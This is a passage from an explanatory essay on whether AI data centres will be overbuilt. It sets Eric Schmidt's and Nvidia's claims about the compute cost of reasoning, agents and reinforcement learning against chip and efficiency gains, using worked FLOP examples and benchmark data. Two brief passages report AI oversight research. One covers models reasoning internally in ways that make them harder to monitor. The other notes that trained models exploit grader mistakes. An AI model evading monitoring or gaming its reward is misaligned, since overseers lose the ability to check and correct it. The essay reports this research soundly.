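# Will AI data centres be overbuilt? Computing demand from reasoning and planning against gains in inference hardware

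## The disagreement over AI capacity and the terms it uses

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the chips on which companies train and run models such as ChatGPT. The industry calls the largest owners, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, hyperscalers. Fortune (2026) put their expected spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion. Industry observers disagree about whether anyone will need all this capacity. Some expect part of it to stand idle within a few years, because each generation of chips does more work than the last. Others expect reasoning and planning models to use whatever capacity the companies build.

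Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, has often argued the second view in public, including in an interview at the TED conference on 11 April 2025, released as TED's *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025). He said that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 go "forward and back" over a problem, trying one approach and then another. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he said this kind of planning needs at least 100 and maybe 1,000 times more computation, and credited the estimate to reports by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had also made a hundredfold claim a few weeks earlier. Schmidt answered the objection that better algorithms will need less power with an old industry joke, "Grove giveth, Gates taketh away." It means that whenever Andy Grove's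 Intel made processors faster, Bill Gates's Microsoft released software that used up the speed.

In July 2025, at the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris, Schmidt was asked whether the spending was a bubble. Reda Sadki quotes his reply in *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*. Schmidt said that most executives in the industry will tell you they are overbuilding and that "there will be overcapacity in two or three years", but each adds that he will be fine and "the other guys are going to lose all their money". Schmidt called this a classic bubble, but he did not share the forecast, because he had "never seen a situation where hardware capacity was not taken up by software".

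He still held this view in March 2026, when he said "Everybody's out of hardware" in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He saw no sign of the bubble that people kept predicting, but he accepted that the gains from adding computation must stop somewhere.

The Intel precedent is weaker support than it sounds, because PC owners had already paid for the processor and running heavier software cost them little extra. In a data centre somebody pays for every use, so demand depends on whether the answer is worth the price.

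### Tokens, training and capacity

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. It produces each token by running the text so far through its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Each multiplication or addition of decimal numbers in this calculation is one FLOP. A model needs roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

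Training sets the model's parameters. The developer feeds the model large amounts of text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The consulting firm Deloitte puts inference at roughly two thirds of all AI computation in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023.

Reinforcement learning is a form of training that contains a great deal of inference. The model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token in those steps takes as much computation to generate as a token in the answer. Test-time compute is the engineers' term for the computation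 a model uses while answering. An agent works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading what comes back. Schmidt's "planning" covers more or less all of this.

Builders usually state a data centre's capacity as electric power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear power station, as Smith (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail*, reports from Schmidt, and Schmidt puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion, chips included. Power is a poor measure of computing, however. A gigawatt of new chips performs far more operations than a gigawatt of old ones, and that difference is what the whole dispute turns on. The better unit is FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and with it both sides of the dispute fit into two lines:

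computation needed = tasks per second × tokens per task × FLOP per token

capacity = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation in the second line means the share of a chip's rated speed that the operator can reach while work is waiting. It is always well below 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data to arrive from memory. When the first line falls below the second, the operator has idle capacity. (Other writers use the same word for the share of chips that customers have rented, which is a different quantity.)

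An example with invented numbers shows how the terms offset one another. Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a second, each task takes 500 tokens, and each token takes 200 billion FLOP. The company needs 10^17 FLOP/s. A chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, delivers a quarter of that at 25 per cent utilisation, so the company needs 400 chips. If it switches to a model that plans, and tokens per task rise 100-fold, Schmidt's lower figure, it needs 40,000 chips. If it then buys chips ten times as fast and finds a model of the same quality that takes a tenth of the FLOP per token, it needs 400 again.

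So Schmidt can be right about tokens per task, and the people who disagree with him can be right about chips and software. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks computing trends, found future demand much harder to estimate than how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce, because demand depends on what models will be able to do and how fast people adopt them. They estimated the chips' output by modelling how chips process a prompt and then generate the reply, and checked the model against real inference experiments.

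### The case for idle capacity

The argument against Schmidt runs in four steps:

1. Each year chips get faster and models need fewer operations per token, so a given sum of money or amount of power serves more tokens.
2. Demand for tokens grows more slowly than the number of tokens the industry can serve.
3. Companies have already ordered chips, buildings and power on the assumption that demand would keep up, and they cannot easily take the orders back.
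4. Some of that capacity therefore goes idle.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is a stronger claim than it looks. The supply of tokens grows with the number of chips as well as their speed. If in one year the number of chips doubles, the average chip in the fleet becomes twice as fast, and FLOP per token halves, then supply grows eightfold, and demand must grow eightfold to keep the chips busy. But showing that chips will sit idle requires an estimate of demand as well as evidence that chips are improving.

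Dave Friedman's *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?* comes closest to stating the whole chain of argument, though as a conditional. If models shrink, chips "become radically more efficient", or inference moves out of the big sites, then multi-gigawatt training campuses "become overbuilt", and their cooling plants and grid connections go to waste. Friedman bases the last step on how long the equipment lasts. Servers last three to five years, but cooling and power equipment lasts 15 to 20, and substations and transmission lines last more than 30, so a company that stops buying chips next year will still own the substation.

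Andrew Trask disputes the demand forecasts in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work.) He argues that the forecasts "don't distinguish waste from fundamental compute requirements". In his view, much of today's computation comes from methods that engineers are improving, and forecasters project the waste forward along with the real need. His evidence includes a report that the cost of using language models falls tenfold a year, by Andreessen Horowitz, the same firm Schmidt credits for his factor of 100 to 1,000. Together the two figures pose a problem for Schmidt's argument, because the move from quick answers to planning multiplies the computation per task once, whereas the fall in cost repeats every year. At tenfold a year, two years of falling costs cancel a hundredfold increase and three years cancel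 a thousandfold one. After that, Schmidt needs many more tasks, or still longer ones, to keep the data centres fully used.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, disputes the comparison some optimists make between AI data centres and railways, which stayed useful after their investors had lost their money. He argued, as Fortune reported in June 2026, that most chips lose value as more advanced versions appear, and that more efficient rivals could displace the high-end models that need so many chips. Deloitte's analysts expect most of the computation in 2026 to run on expensive, power-hungry chips. They describe but reject a scenario in which cheap inference-only chips, some of them outside data centres, leave the world needing fewer or smaller sites.

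Andrew Feldman, who shared a stage with Schmidt at the RAISE Summit, heads Cerebras, which makes a very large chip that is especially fast at inference. The organisers' summary, RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt & Andrew Feldman*, includes no forecast by Feldman of idle data centres. It lists a case for speed (users stay with products that respond quickly) and a discussion of why demand may shift towards inference. Schmidt sees no threat in such chips. On the Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep183 eric schmidt superintelligence transcript* (2025), he said that a start-up pitches him an inference chip every week or so, and that the hardware seemed to be arriving just as software needed it.

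The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the capacity arrives on time. Schmidt (2026), in the Fortune article *Eric Schmidt*, cites an analysis of nearly 800 large projects in which up to half of the capacity due in 2026 looked unlikely to come online on schedule. Of roughly 16 gigawatts expected, only about 5 gigawatts of power generation were under construction. Delays on that scale give demand more time to catch up, but they can also leave chips idle for reasons unrelated to demand. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview reported by Tom's Hardware that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked power. Idle chips are therefore weak evidence of overbuilding unless one knows why they are idle.

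The most common reply to the idle-capacity argument is that the industry is short of capacity now. Martin Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, describes providers struggling to serve customers at peak times. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has collected similar statements from chief executives, from Sam Altman of OpenAI in February 2025 ("out of GPUs") to Lip-Bu Tan of Intel in February 2026 ("No relief until 2028"). These statements are good evidence that the machines were not idle when the executives spoke, but they provide little evidence about the forecast that Schmidt attributed to his fellow executives. That forecast was for "two or three years" from July 2025, which means mid-2027 to mid-2028, and as of December 2026 that period has not begun.

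### Idle capacity and capacity that loses money

"Overbuilding" can mean that machines stand idle, or that they run without earning back what they cost. Schmidt's own figures serve for an example. On the Moonshots podcast he took a data centre that costs $50 billion and spread the cost over three or four years. Over four years that is $12.5 billion a year, before electricity and staff. (Friedman's longer lifetimes for power and cooling equipment would bring the annual figure down somewhat.)

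If every chip in this data centre is busy day and night, but competition has pushed prices so low that customers pay only $10 billion a year, the owner loses $2.5 billion a year. The owner would instead make a profit of $1.5 billion a year if 30 per cent of the chips had no work but customers badly needed the rest and paid $14 billion a year to use them.

Too much capacity is likely to show up as low rental prices before it shows up as idle data centres. An owner with idle chips has already paid for them, and will rent them out at any price that covers the cost of running them. How much new use the low prices attract is a separate question, which economists discuss as the Jevons paradox.

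Several warnings cited as predictions of a glut are about financial losses. Fortune (2025) collected three of them in October 2025. Altman said that "people will overinvest and lose money", David Solomon of Goldman Sachs expected a lot of capital to bring no return, and Jeff Bezos spoke of "kind of an industrial bubble". None of them mentioned idle machines in these remarks. At the end of that year, Fortune (2025) reported warnings from the investors Alex Davis and Jim Chanos, who both think the technology is valuable but the business of housing it is a bad one. Chanos calls it a "commodity business" and bets against neoclouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

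Schmidt's claim that software always uses up the available hardware addresses only the worry that data centres will sit idle. He is much closer to the sceptics on whether investors will lose money. He told the Moonshots hosts that the economics of these data centres "are unproven" and that in most places the revenue "is not there yet". At the Sifted Summit in October 2025 he said, "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue," as John Thornhill reports in *AI's double bubble trouble*. Lewin (2025), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*, explains his reasoning that an industrial bubble can do good even after it bursts. Schmidt's views are consistent, because every chip could be used and many of the people who paid for the chips could still lose their money.

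Most of these speakers have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Huang has said there is no chance of a glut in the next two to three years. Cerebras gains when customers care about fast inference. Chanos is a short-seller who profits if the neoclouds' shares fall. Schmidt co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which plans data centre campuses in West Texas with their own power supply. *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business* (Blum, 2026) reports that Bolt had raised $150 million by January 2026 and aims for 10 gigawatts, and that Schmidt explained the venture by "the virtually infinite demand for compute". Schmidt signed his article on late projects as Bolt's chairman, and in it he recommends Bolt's own approach of building data centres next to their own power plants. His factor of 100 may still be right, but he took it from someone else's reports and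 gave no measurement of his own.

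## How much more computation reasoning and planning take

Schmidt's claimed factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to tokens per task, the middle term in the formula for computation needed. Engineers can increase tokens per task in several ways. These methods multiply the computation needed for an ordinary answer by anywhere from about 20 to several thousand, so no single figure for "planning" covers them all.

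### Four ways to spend computation on an answer

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to generate a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step becomes part of the model's input for the next.

A developer can also have the model attempt the question many times and keep one attempt. If the answers are easy to compare, like the result of a calculation, the developer takes the most common one (majority voting). Otherwise a second model scores the attempts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Sixteen attempts take sixteen times as much computation as one, but they can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait longer.

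In search with backtracking, the model proposes several possible next steps for a partial solution, a scoring program rates them, and the system extends the promising ones, returning to an earlier branch when one fails. The amount of computation depends mostly on how early the system drops bad branches. With five options at each of three stages, a full search generates 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 steps. If the system keeps only the two best options at each stage, it generates 5 + 10 + 10 = 25.

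An agent calls the model again for every action, such as reading a file, running a test or editing the code. For each call, the model also needs the history of the task so far.

Planning means comparing courses of action before committing to one, so the word best fits search with backtracking. A vote among finished answers does not make that comparison. In practice, a reasoning model can do much the same as a backtracking search within a single written chain, by trying an approach, dropping it and starting another. This is the "forward and back" that Schmidt described in o3 and R1, and it takes as much computation as any other chain of the same length. Agents also do some planning, but they use most of their tokens for rereading.

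### A worked example

This example has illustrative numbers for a model that uses 32 billion parameters, and therefore about 64 billion FLOP, for each token. It leaves out the user's first prompt and attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones.

| What the model does | Tokens processed | FLOP | Multiple of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly in 500 tokens | 500 | 32 trillion | 1 |
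| Writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first | 10,500 | 672 trillion | 21 |
| Makes 16 such reasoned attempts | 168,000 | about 10,800 trillion | 336 |
| Works as an agent: 50 calls, each with 2,000 new input and 1,000 output tokens | 150,000 | 9,600 trillion | 300 |
| Works as the same agent, but processes 25,000 tokens of input afresh at each call | 1,300,000 | 83,200 trillion | 2,600 |

The two agent rows differ only in caching. After a model processes a piece of text, the provider can store the intermediate results and reuse them at the next call, so that only new tokens need the full calculation. In the last row the provider stores nothing, so the model processes 25,000 tokens, including the 2,000 new ones, in each of the fifty calls. The total would be higher still if the agent kept its whole history, which grows by 3,000 tokens a call, and reprocessed it every time. It would then process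 3.8 million tokens, or 7,650 times as many as the direct answer. This reprocessing grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so twice as many calls require about four times as much of it.

The example assumes that a token of reasoning takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Energy measurements on Nvidia's Blackwell chips support this. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared models with their thinking mode on and off, and within each set of reasoning questions the energy per token differed by less than 1 per cent. Nearly all the extra energy used in thinking mode came from the extra tokens. With agents, however, each turn generally took more energy than the one before, and the chips were sometimes idle while the agent waited for its tools.

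FLOP are also an imperfect guide to cost. A chip can process many input tokens together, but it has to produce output tokens one after another, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Output therefore takes more hardware time for the same arithmetic, and providers charge more for it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of new input, $40 per million of output and $0.40 per million of cached input. At those prices, the direct answer in the example costs 2 cents. The agent costs about $3.30 with caching (160 times as much) and $12 without it (600 times as much). Both multiples are much smaller than the 2,600 in the table.

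### Where the hundredfold figures come from

In Nvidia's March 2025 keynote, Huang said that reasoning and agents had made the computation needed "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year" (Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). He allowed that a model might write 100 times more tokens, but he calculated the figure as "10 times tokens, 10 times faster". A reasoning model writes ten times as many tokens, and because users will not wait ten times as long, the data centre has to deliver them ten times as fast.

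Only the increase in tokens adds arithmetic. A model that writes 5,000 tokens instead of 500 performs ten times as many FLOP, whether the tokens arrive in ten seconds or a hundred. Faster delivery does take more hardware per user, and Huang explained why. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and one pass through the parameters can serve many users. When more users share a pass, the chips produce more tokens in total, but each user's tokens arrive more slowly. On Huang's figures, a megawatt of Hopper chips (the H100's generation) produces about 2.5 million tokens a second when users share passes in very large groups, but only about 100,000 when each user receives 100 tokens a second. Throughput falls by a factor of 25, although each token still takes the same number of FLOP.

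The tenfold rise in speed lowers utilisation, so it should be counted under capacity. It applies only when someone is waiting for the result, because an agent that works overnight can share its chips with many others.

Glenn Lockwood, in *GTC 2025 recap*, split the claim into the same two factors and called both "completely made up". That is a little too harsh about the number of tokens, because Huang did show one piece of evidence for it. Nvidia had asked two models to seat wedding guests according to a list of constraints. An older model answered incorrectly in 439 tokens, while R1 answered correctly in about 8,600, some 20 times as many. But this was one question, which Nvidia picked for a stage demonstration.

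A year later, in his March 2026 keynote, Huang gave far larger figures (transcript in NVIDIA, 2026). He said that over two years the computation needed for a piece of work had grown 10,000 times and usage perhaps 100 times, for a combined increase of a million times. He showed no calculation, and described the result as "the feeling that we all have". A factor of 10,000 is larger than that in any row of the worked example. It might fit someone who went from asking a chatbot short questions to running an agent on a very long task, but not the average user.

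Deloitte says long thinking takes more than 100 times the computation of a simple request such as summarising an email, but its source is Nvidia's own blog, so the figure is not an independent estimate. In a post there, *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, Kari Briski wrote that reasoning "can easily require over 100x compute for challenging queries". Her example was complex, customised code that takes a model minutes or even hours to write, and she gave no source or calculation for the figure. Nvidia has since repeated the number for "incredibly complex tasks" in its marketing for the Blackwell Ultra chip. Deloitte left out the restriction to challenging queries, although its analysts say elsewhere in the same article that such methods can be overkill for the vast majority of consumer uses.

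Two of the three estimates of a hundredfold increase therefore come from Nvidia, which sells the chips. Schmidt says his range comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. By the arithmetic above, 100 to 1,000 times as much computation is reasonable for agents, or for a model that makes many attempts. It looks too high for a single chain of reasoning, which is how R1 worked in Nvidia's demonstration.

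### Tokens that models have used in tests

In most measurements on single questions, reasoning increases computation less than a hundredfold. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on IMO AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). A typical reasoning trace was 5,000 to 30,000 tokens long, depending on the test, the model and the prompt, which is 10 to 60 times the length of a 500-token answer. These questions are hard by design, and the count for the same question can vary, since the paper's main finding is that the text around a question can shorten the reasoning.

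Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that an agent task took, on average, 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn reasoning question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted every problem four times, using the same agent program.

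These multiples include everything the agent reread. In the team's closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest category of tokens at every stage of the work, and also the largest cost, even though each cached token is cheap. The multiple of 3,500 is therefore comparable with the uncached row of the worked example, and the computation the provider performed must have risen by much less. The paper gives no FLOP figures. As an illustration, if new input and output made up a tenth of the total, the multiple for fresh computation would be about 350, but I don't know the actual share.

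Token use also varied a great deal between attempts. Across a model's four runs at a problem, the highest-token run used on average about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The extra tokens often didn't improve accuracy, which rose a little from the lowest-token run to the next and then levelled off. In the high-token runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

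An earlier comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), found a similar spread among coding agents tested on bugs that need changes in several separate places. OpenAI's Codex read about 92,000 input tokens per bug, Google's Gemini-cli 1.23 million and Qwen Code 1.61 million. (The paper's figure for Claude Code works out at about 800 tokens, too few to be everything the agent read.) Failed repairs used more tokens than successful ones, about a third more for Codex and more than five times as many for Gemini-cli.

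Some of this is the kind of waste Trask describes. Agents would do the same work with fewer tokens if they stopped reopening the same files and gave up sooner on hopeless tasks.

### Whether the multiples will last

Developers are already shortening their models' reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared OpenAI's September model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same coding-agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens and scored two points higher. It also matched the older model's score with fewer tokens on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a broader collection of tests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that a full run of the index's nine tests took 42 million output tokens, against a median of 62 million for comparable models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with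 still fewer output tokens.

Users can also save tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied how people describe a coding task to an agent and found that a careful description substantially cuts token use on some tasks.

The trend has exceptions. GPT-6.1 Sol used 10 to 30 per cent more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced after a week, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). It scored four points higher and cost 31 per cent less per task at its highest setting. OpenAI had not changed the price of output, so the saving must have come from input, either because the model read less or because cached text was discounted more. Counting only output tokens can therefore mislead about whether an agent's total use rose or fell.

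Using fewer tokens may not reduce computation in the same proportion, either. GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI charged more because the model is larger, FLOP per token rose and cancelled part of the saving. The saving is real if OpenAI charged more because customers would pay, but prices alone can't show which reason applies.

Models don't need to reason at length about every question. Developers offer settings for the amount of effort, and they can train a model to answer easy questions immediately. This should bring average computation per question well below the figures for hard test questions. But models still match effort to difficulty poorly. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long a professional would need for each problem, and found only a modest correlation (0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical ranking). Of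 the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

Most requests are simple, and Deloitte's remark about overkill suggests they will stay so, but a small number of heavy tasks can still dominate the total computation. Suppose that of every 100 requests, 89 get the direct answer from the worked example, 10 get the reasoned one and one goes to the agent with caching. Together they take 89 + 210 + 300 = 599 times the computation of one direct answer, or about six times per request, and the single agent task accounts for half of the total. For the average to reach 100 times a direct answer, about a third of all requests would have to be agent tasks of that size. Schmidt's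 factor can therefore hold for planning and still be far too high as an average across all requests.

### Reasoning that does not appear on the page

The newest objection comes from safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studies how much of a model's reasoning people can read. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. One of its tests bears directly on how much computation reasoning takes. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier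 models could solve.

If a model can do internally what used to take 10,000 written tokens, most of the 21-fold increase in the worked example disappears, because writing fewer tokens takes less computation when the number of FLOP per token is fixed.

There are two reasons not to cut the forecasts by that much yet. First, the test measured what GPT-6 Astra can do when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning, but in ordinary use the model still writes a lot, and it used 42 million tokens on the Intelligence Index. Second, the number of FLOP per token may not stay fixed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the ability to reason without written steps to some changes of architecture and to better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can improve pretraining by using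 a larger model, which takes more FLOP for every token it reads or writes. Some architectures also pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation that a token count doesn't include. Some of the computation may therefore move from the written chain into each token, and some into training.

Together, the measurements suggest that tokens per task rose steeply when reasoning models replaced models that answered at once, but are now falling for tasks of fixed difficulty. The evidence for the fall is good but narrow, since it comes mostly from one developer's models in the autumn of 2026. A threefold saving like GPT-6 Astra's would cut the computation used by the cached agent in the worked example from the equivalent of 300 direct answers to 100.

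Harder tasks can easily make up that difference for an individual user. On Bai's figures, somebody who moves from chatting about code to handing whole problems to an agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens per task, and would still use 400 times as many after a threefold saving. Within agent work the effect is much weaker, because difficulty and token use are only loosely related. Whether harder tasks make up the difference across the industry depends on how many people make that move. Total token counts are better evidence of this than tests on a fixed set of problems, which cannot measure it.

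## How much computation reinforcement learning adds to training

Reasoning models generate a lot of text before any customer uses them, because reinforcement learning consists largely of the model attempting problems. Laboratories also run experiments to learn how to train the next model. Neither kind of work depends on how many tokens a customer's task takes, so both could fill data centres even while tokens per task fall.

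### One step of reinforcement learning

In each cycle of a reinforcement learning run, the current model makes several attempts at every problem in a batch, and a program scores them, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. A run repeats this cycle, often thousands of times.

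If the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example trains on batches of 625 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 10,000 tokens per rollout, each step produces 100 million tokens. Generating a token takes two FLOP per parameter. Training on it takes about six, because the chips run the token through the model again and then work backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The utilisation figures below are invented.

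| Part of the step | FLOP | Utilisation | Hours on one chip rated at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollouts | 6.4 × 10^18 | 5% | 36 |
| Updating the parameters | 19.2 × 10^18 | 40% | 13 |

Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but nearly three quarters of the chip time. The update runs at higher utilisation because the rollout is already written, so the chips can process all its tokens together, as they do with a user's input. Generation takes most of the chip time whenever its utilisation is less than a third of the update's.

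The share of computation spent generating rollouts rises further if the developer discards rollouts that teach the model nothing, or if chips that finish early have to wait for the longest rollouts. It falls if the developer generates many rollouts together, which is easier in reinforcement learning than in a chat service because no user is waiting for a reply.

Since generating rollouts is ordinary inference, developers can run it on separate chips. According to NVIDIA, the search company Perplexity does this and copies the updated parameters of trillion-parameter models from the training machines to the inference machines in under two seconds. Faster inference chips therefore speed up training too. If new chips generated the rollouts in the table ten times as fast, the step would take about 17 chip-hours instead of 49.

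### One score for thousands of tokens

In 100 million tokens of ordinary text, a model makes 100 million predictions, each of which can be checked against the token that came next. The RL step above processes the same number of tokens but yields only 10,000 scores. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each score carries 0.08 bits on average. All 16 attempts at such a problem fail 85 per cent of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the 160,000 tokens because no rollout is better than the others.

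A single score also doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. If a rollout contains two wrong turns and then a correct proof, the update makes the wrong turns more likely along with the proof, and the error averages out only over many rollouts. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated that RL receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. Longer tasks reduce the amount further, because an agent scored once every million tokens gets a hundredth as many scores per token as a model scored once every 10,000.

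Developers have several ways to get more from each rollout. They can score the intermediate steps or give partial credit for each test that a program passes, though a model that grades steps also uses computation and can make mistakes that the trained model learns to exploit. They can update several times on the same rollouts, until the model has changed so much that its old attempts are a poor guide. They can choose problems that the model solves about half the time, which avoids many of the wasted batches. They can also train a second model to imitate the first one's successful rollouts, so that the second model learns from every token. Laboratories that spend billions on computing have a strong incentive to look for better methods before they pay for a thousand times more of the present one.

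Counting bits also treats all information as equally useful. Much of what a model learns from ordinary text concerns phrasing and stray facts, and one bit about whether a proof works may be as useful as thousands of those. Anthropic's data on its Claude models support this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The tests used different settings for different models, and some of the gain comes from reasoning for longer at answer time, so the figures don't isolate the effect of RL.

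### What ten times more reinforcement learning buys

Ord tried to measure the returns to RL from charts OpenAI had published. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against the computation used in RL and against the computation used in answering. Increasing the answering computation about a hundredfold raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL computation raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. In a later chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL computation increased 10,000-fold.

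Ord used these slopes to derive a rule of thumb that ten times more RL improves a model about as much as letting it reason three times as long. He combined this with other researchers' estimates that a hundredfold increase in training computation is worth a thousandfold increase in inference. On that basis, matching one jump between GPT generations, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a millionfold increase in RL.

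RL looked cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. This table follows Ord's reasoning, with pretraining set to 1:

| RL computation | Total training computation | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each row brings the same improvement, but the first tenfold increase adds 9 per cent to the total computation used in training, while the third multiplies it by 5.5. After GPT-5, he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase that would add little to the total, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The academic version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that most further gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning. If he is right, demand for training will level off and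 demand for inference will grow.

A large increase in RL can still reduce total computation. A model with ten times the RL could reach its predecessor's performance with a third of the reasoning tokens. Going from the third row to the fourth adds nine pretraining runs' worth of computation and cuts inference by two thirds, so total computation falls if the model's lifetime inference would otherwise have exceeded about 13.5 pretraining runs. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily pass that point, though it might not use less computation overall if customers responded by giving the model harder work.

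Ord had little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes come from one company and mostly one mathematics test. He also had no figure for the RL computation used in GPT-5, and observed only that its results would be consistent with another tenfold increase. GPT-6 Astra's use of a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol would also be consistent with a tenfold increase, but better pretraining could have had the same effect.

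His premise that gains from pretraining had stalled has not held up. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. His claim that early gains from RL took little computation fits the record better. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and RL.

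### The share in named models, and the thirtyfold claim

Developers rarely publish how much of a model's training went to RL. Ord supposes, for illustration, that RL added 1 per cent to the pretraining computation of OpenAI's o1 and 10 per cent to that of o3. The tenfold increase comes from OpenAI's chart, but the percentages are his guesses. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published more than most. Its technical report on V3, from December 2024, lists separate chip hours for pretraining and post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. The company later said that post-training for V3.2 used more than 10 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Elon Musk's xAI showed a chart in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 in which RL used about as much computation as pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that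 level but were probably close.

Deloitte gives a far higher figure, saying that post-training in aggregate takes 30 times the computation of training the original model. Its source, as for its hundredfold figure for reasoning, is Briski's post on Nvidia's blog, but Briski was writing about all the derivatives of a popular open model. Briski wrote that there can be hundreds or thousands of these, which other organisations adapt to their own purposes, and that developing this whole "ecosystem" could take around 30 times the computation of pretraining. A thousand derivatives would reach that total if each took 3 per cent of the pretraining computation.

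Deloitte's phrase "in aggregate" may be left over from the original meaning, but a reader would naturally take the sentence to describe the making of one model. Briski's post doesn't support that reading, and the figure is 30 times what xAI showed for Grok 4. The figure is possible as a total for the ecosystem around a very popular open model, but Briski gives no calculation, and most of the techniques she lists need less compute than large-scale RL.

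### Training runs under 10^26 operations

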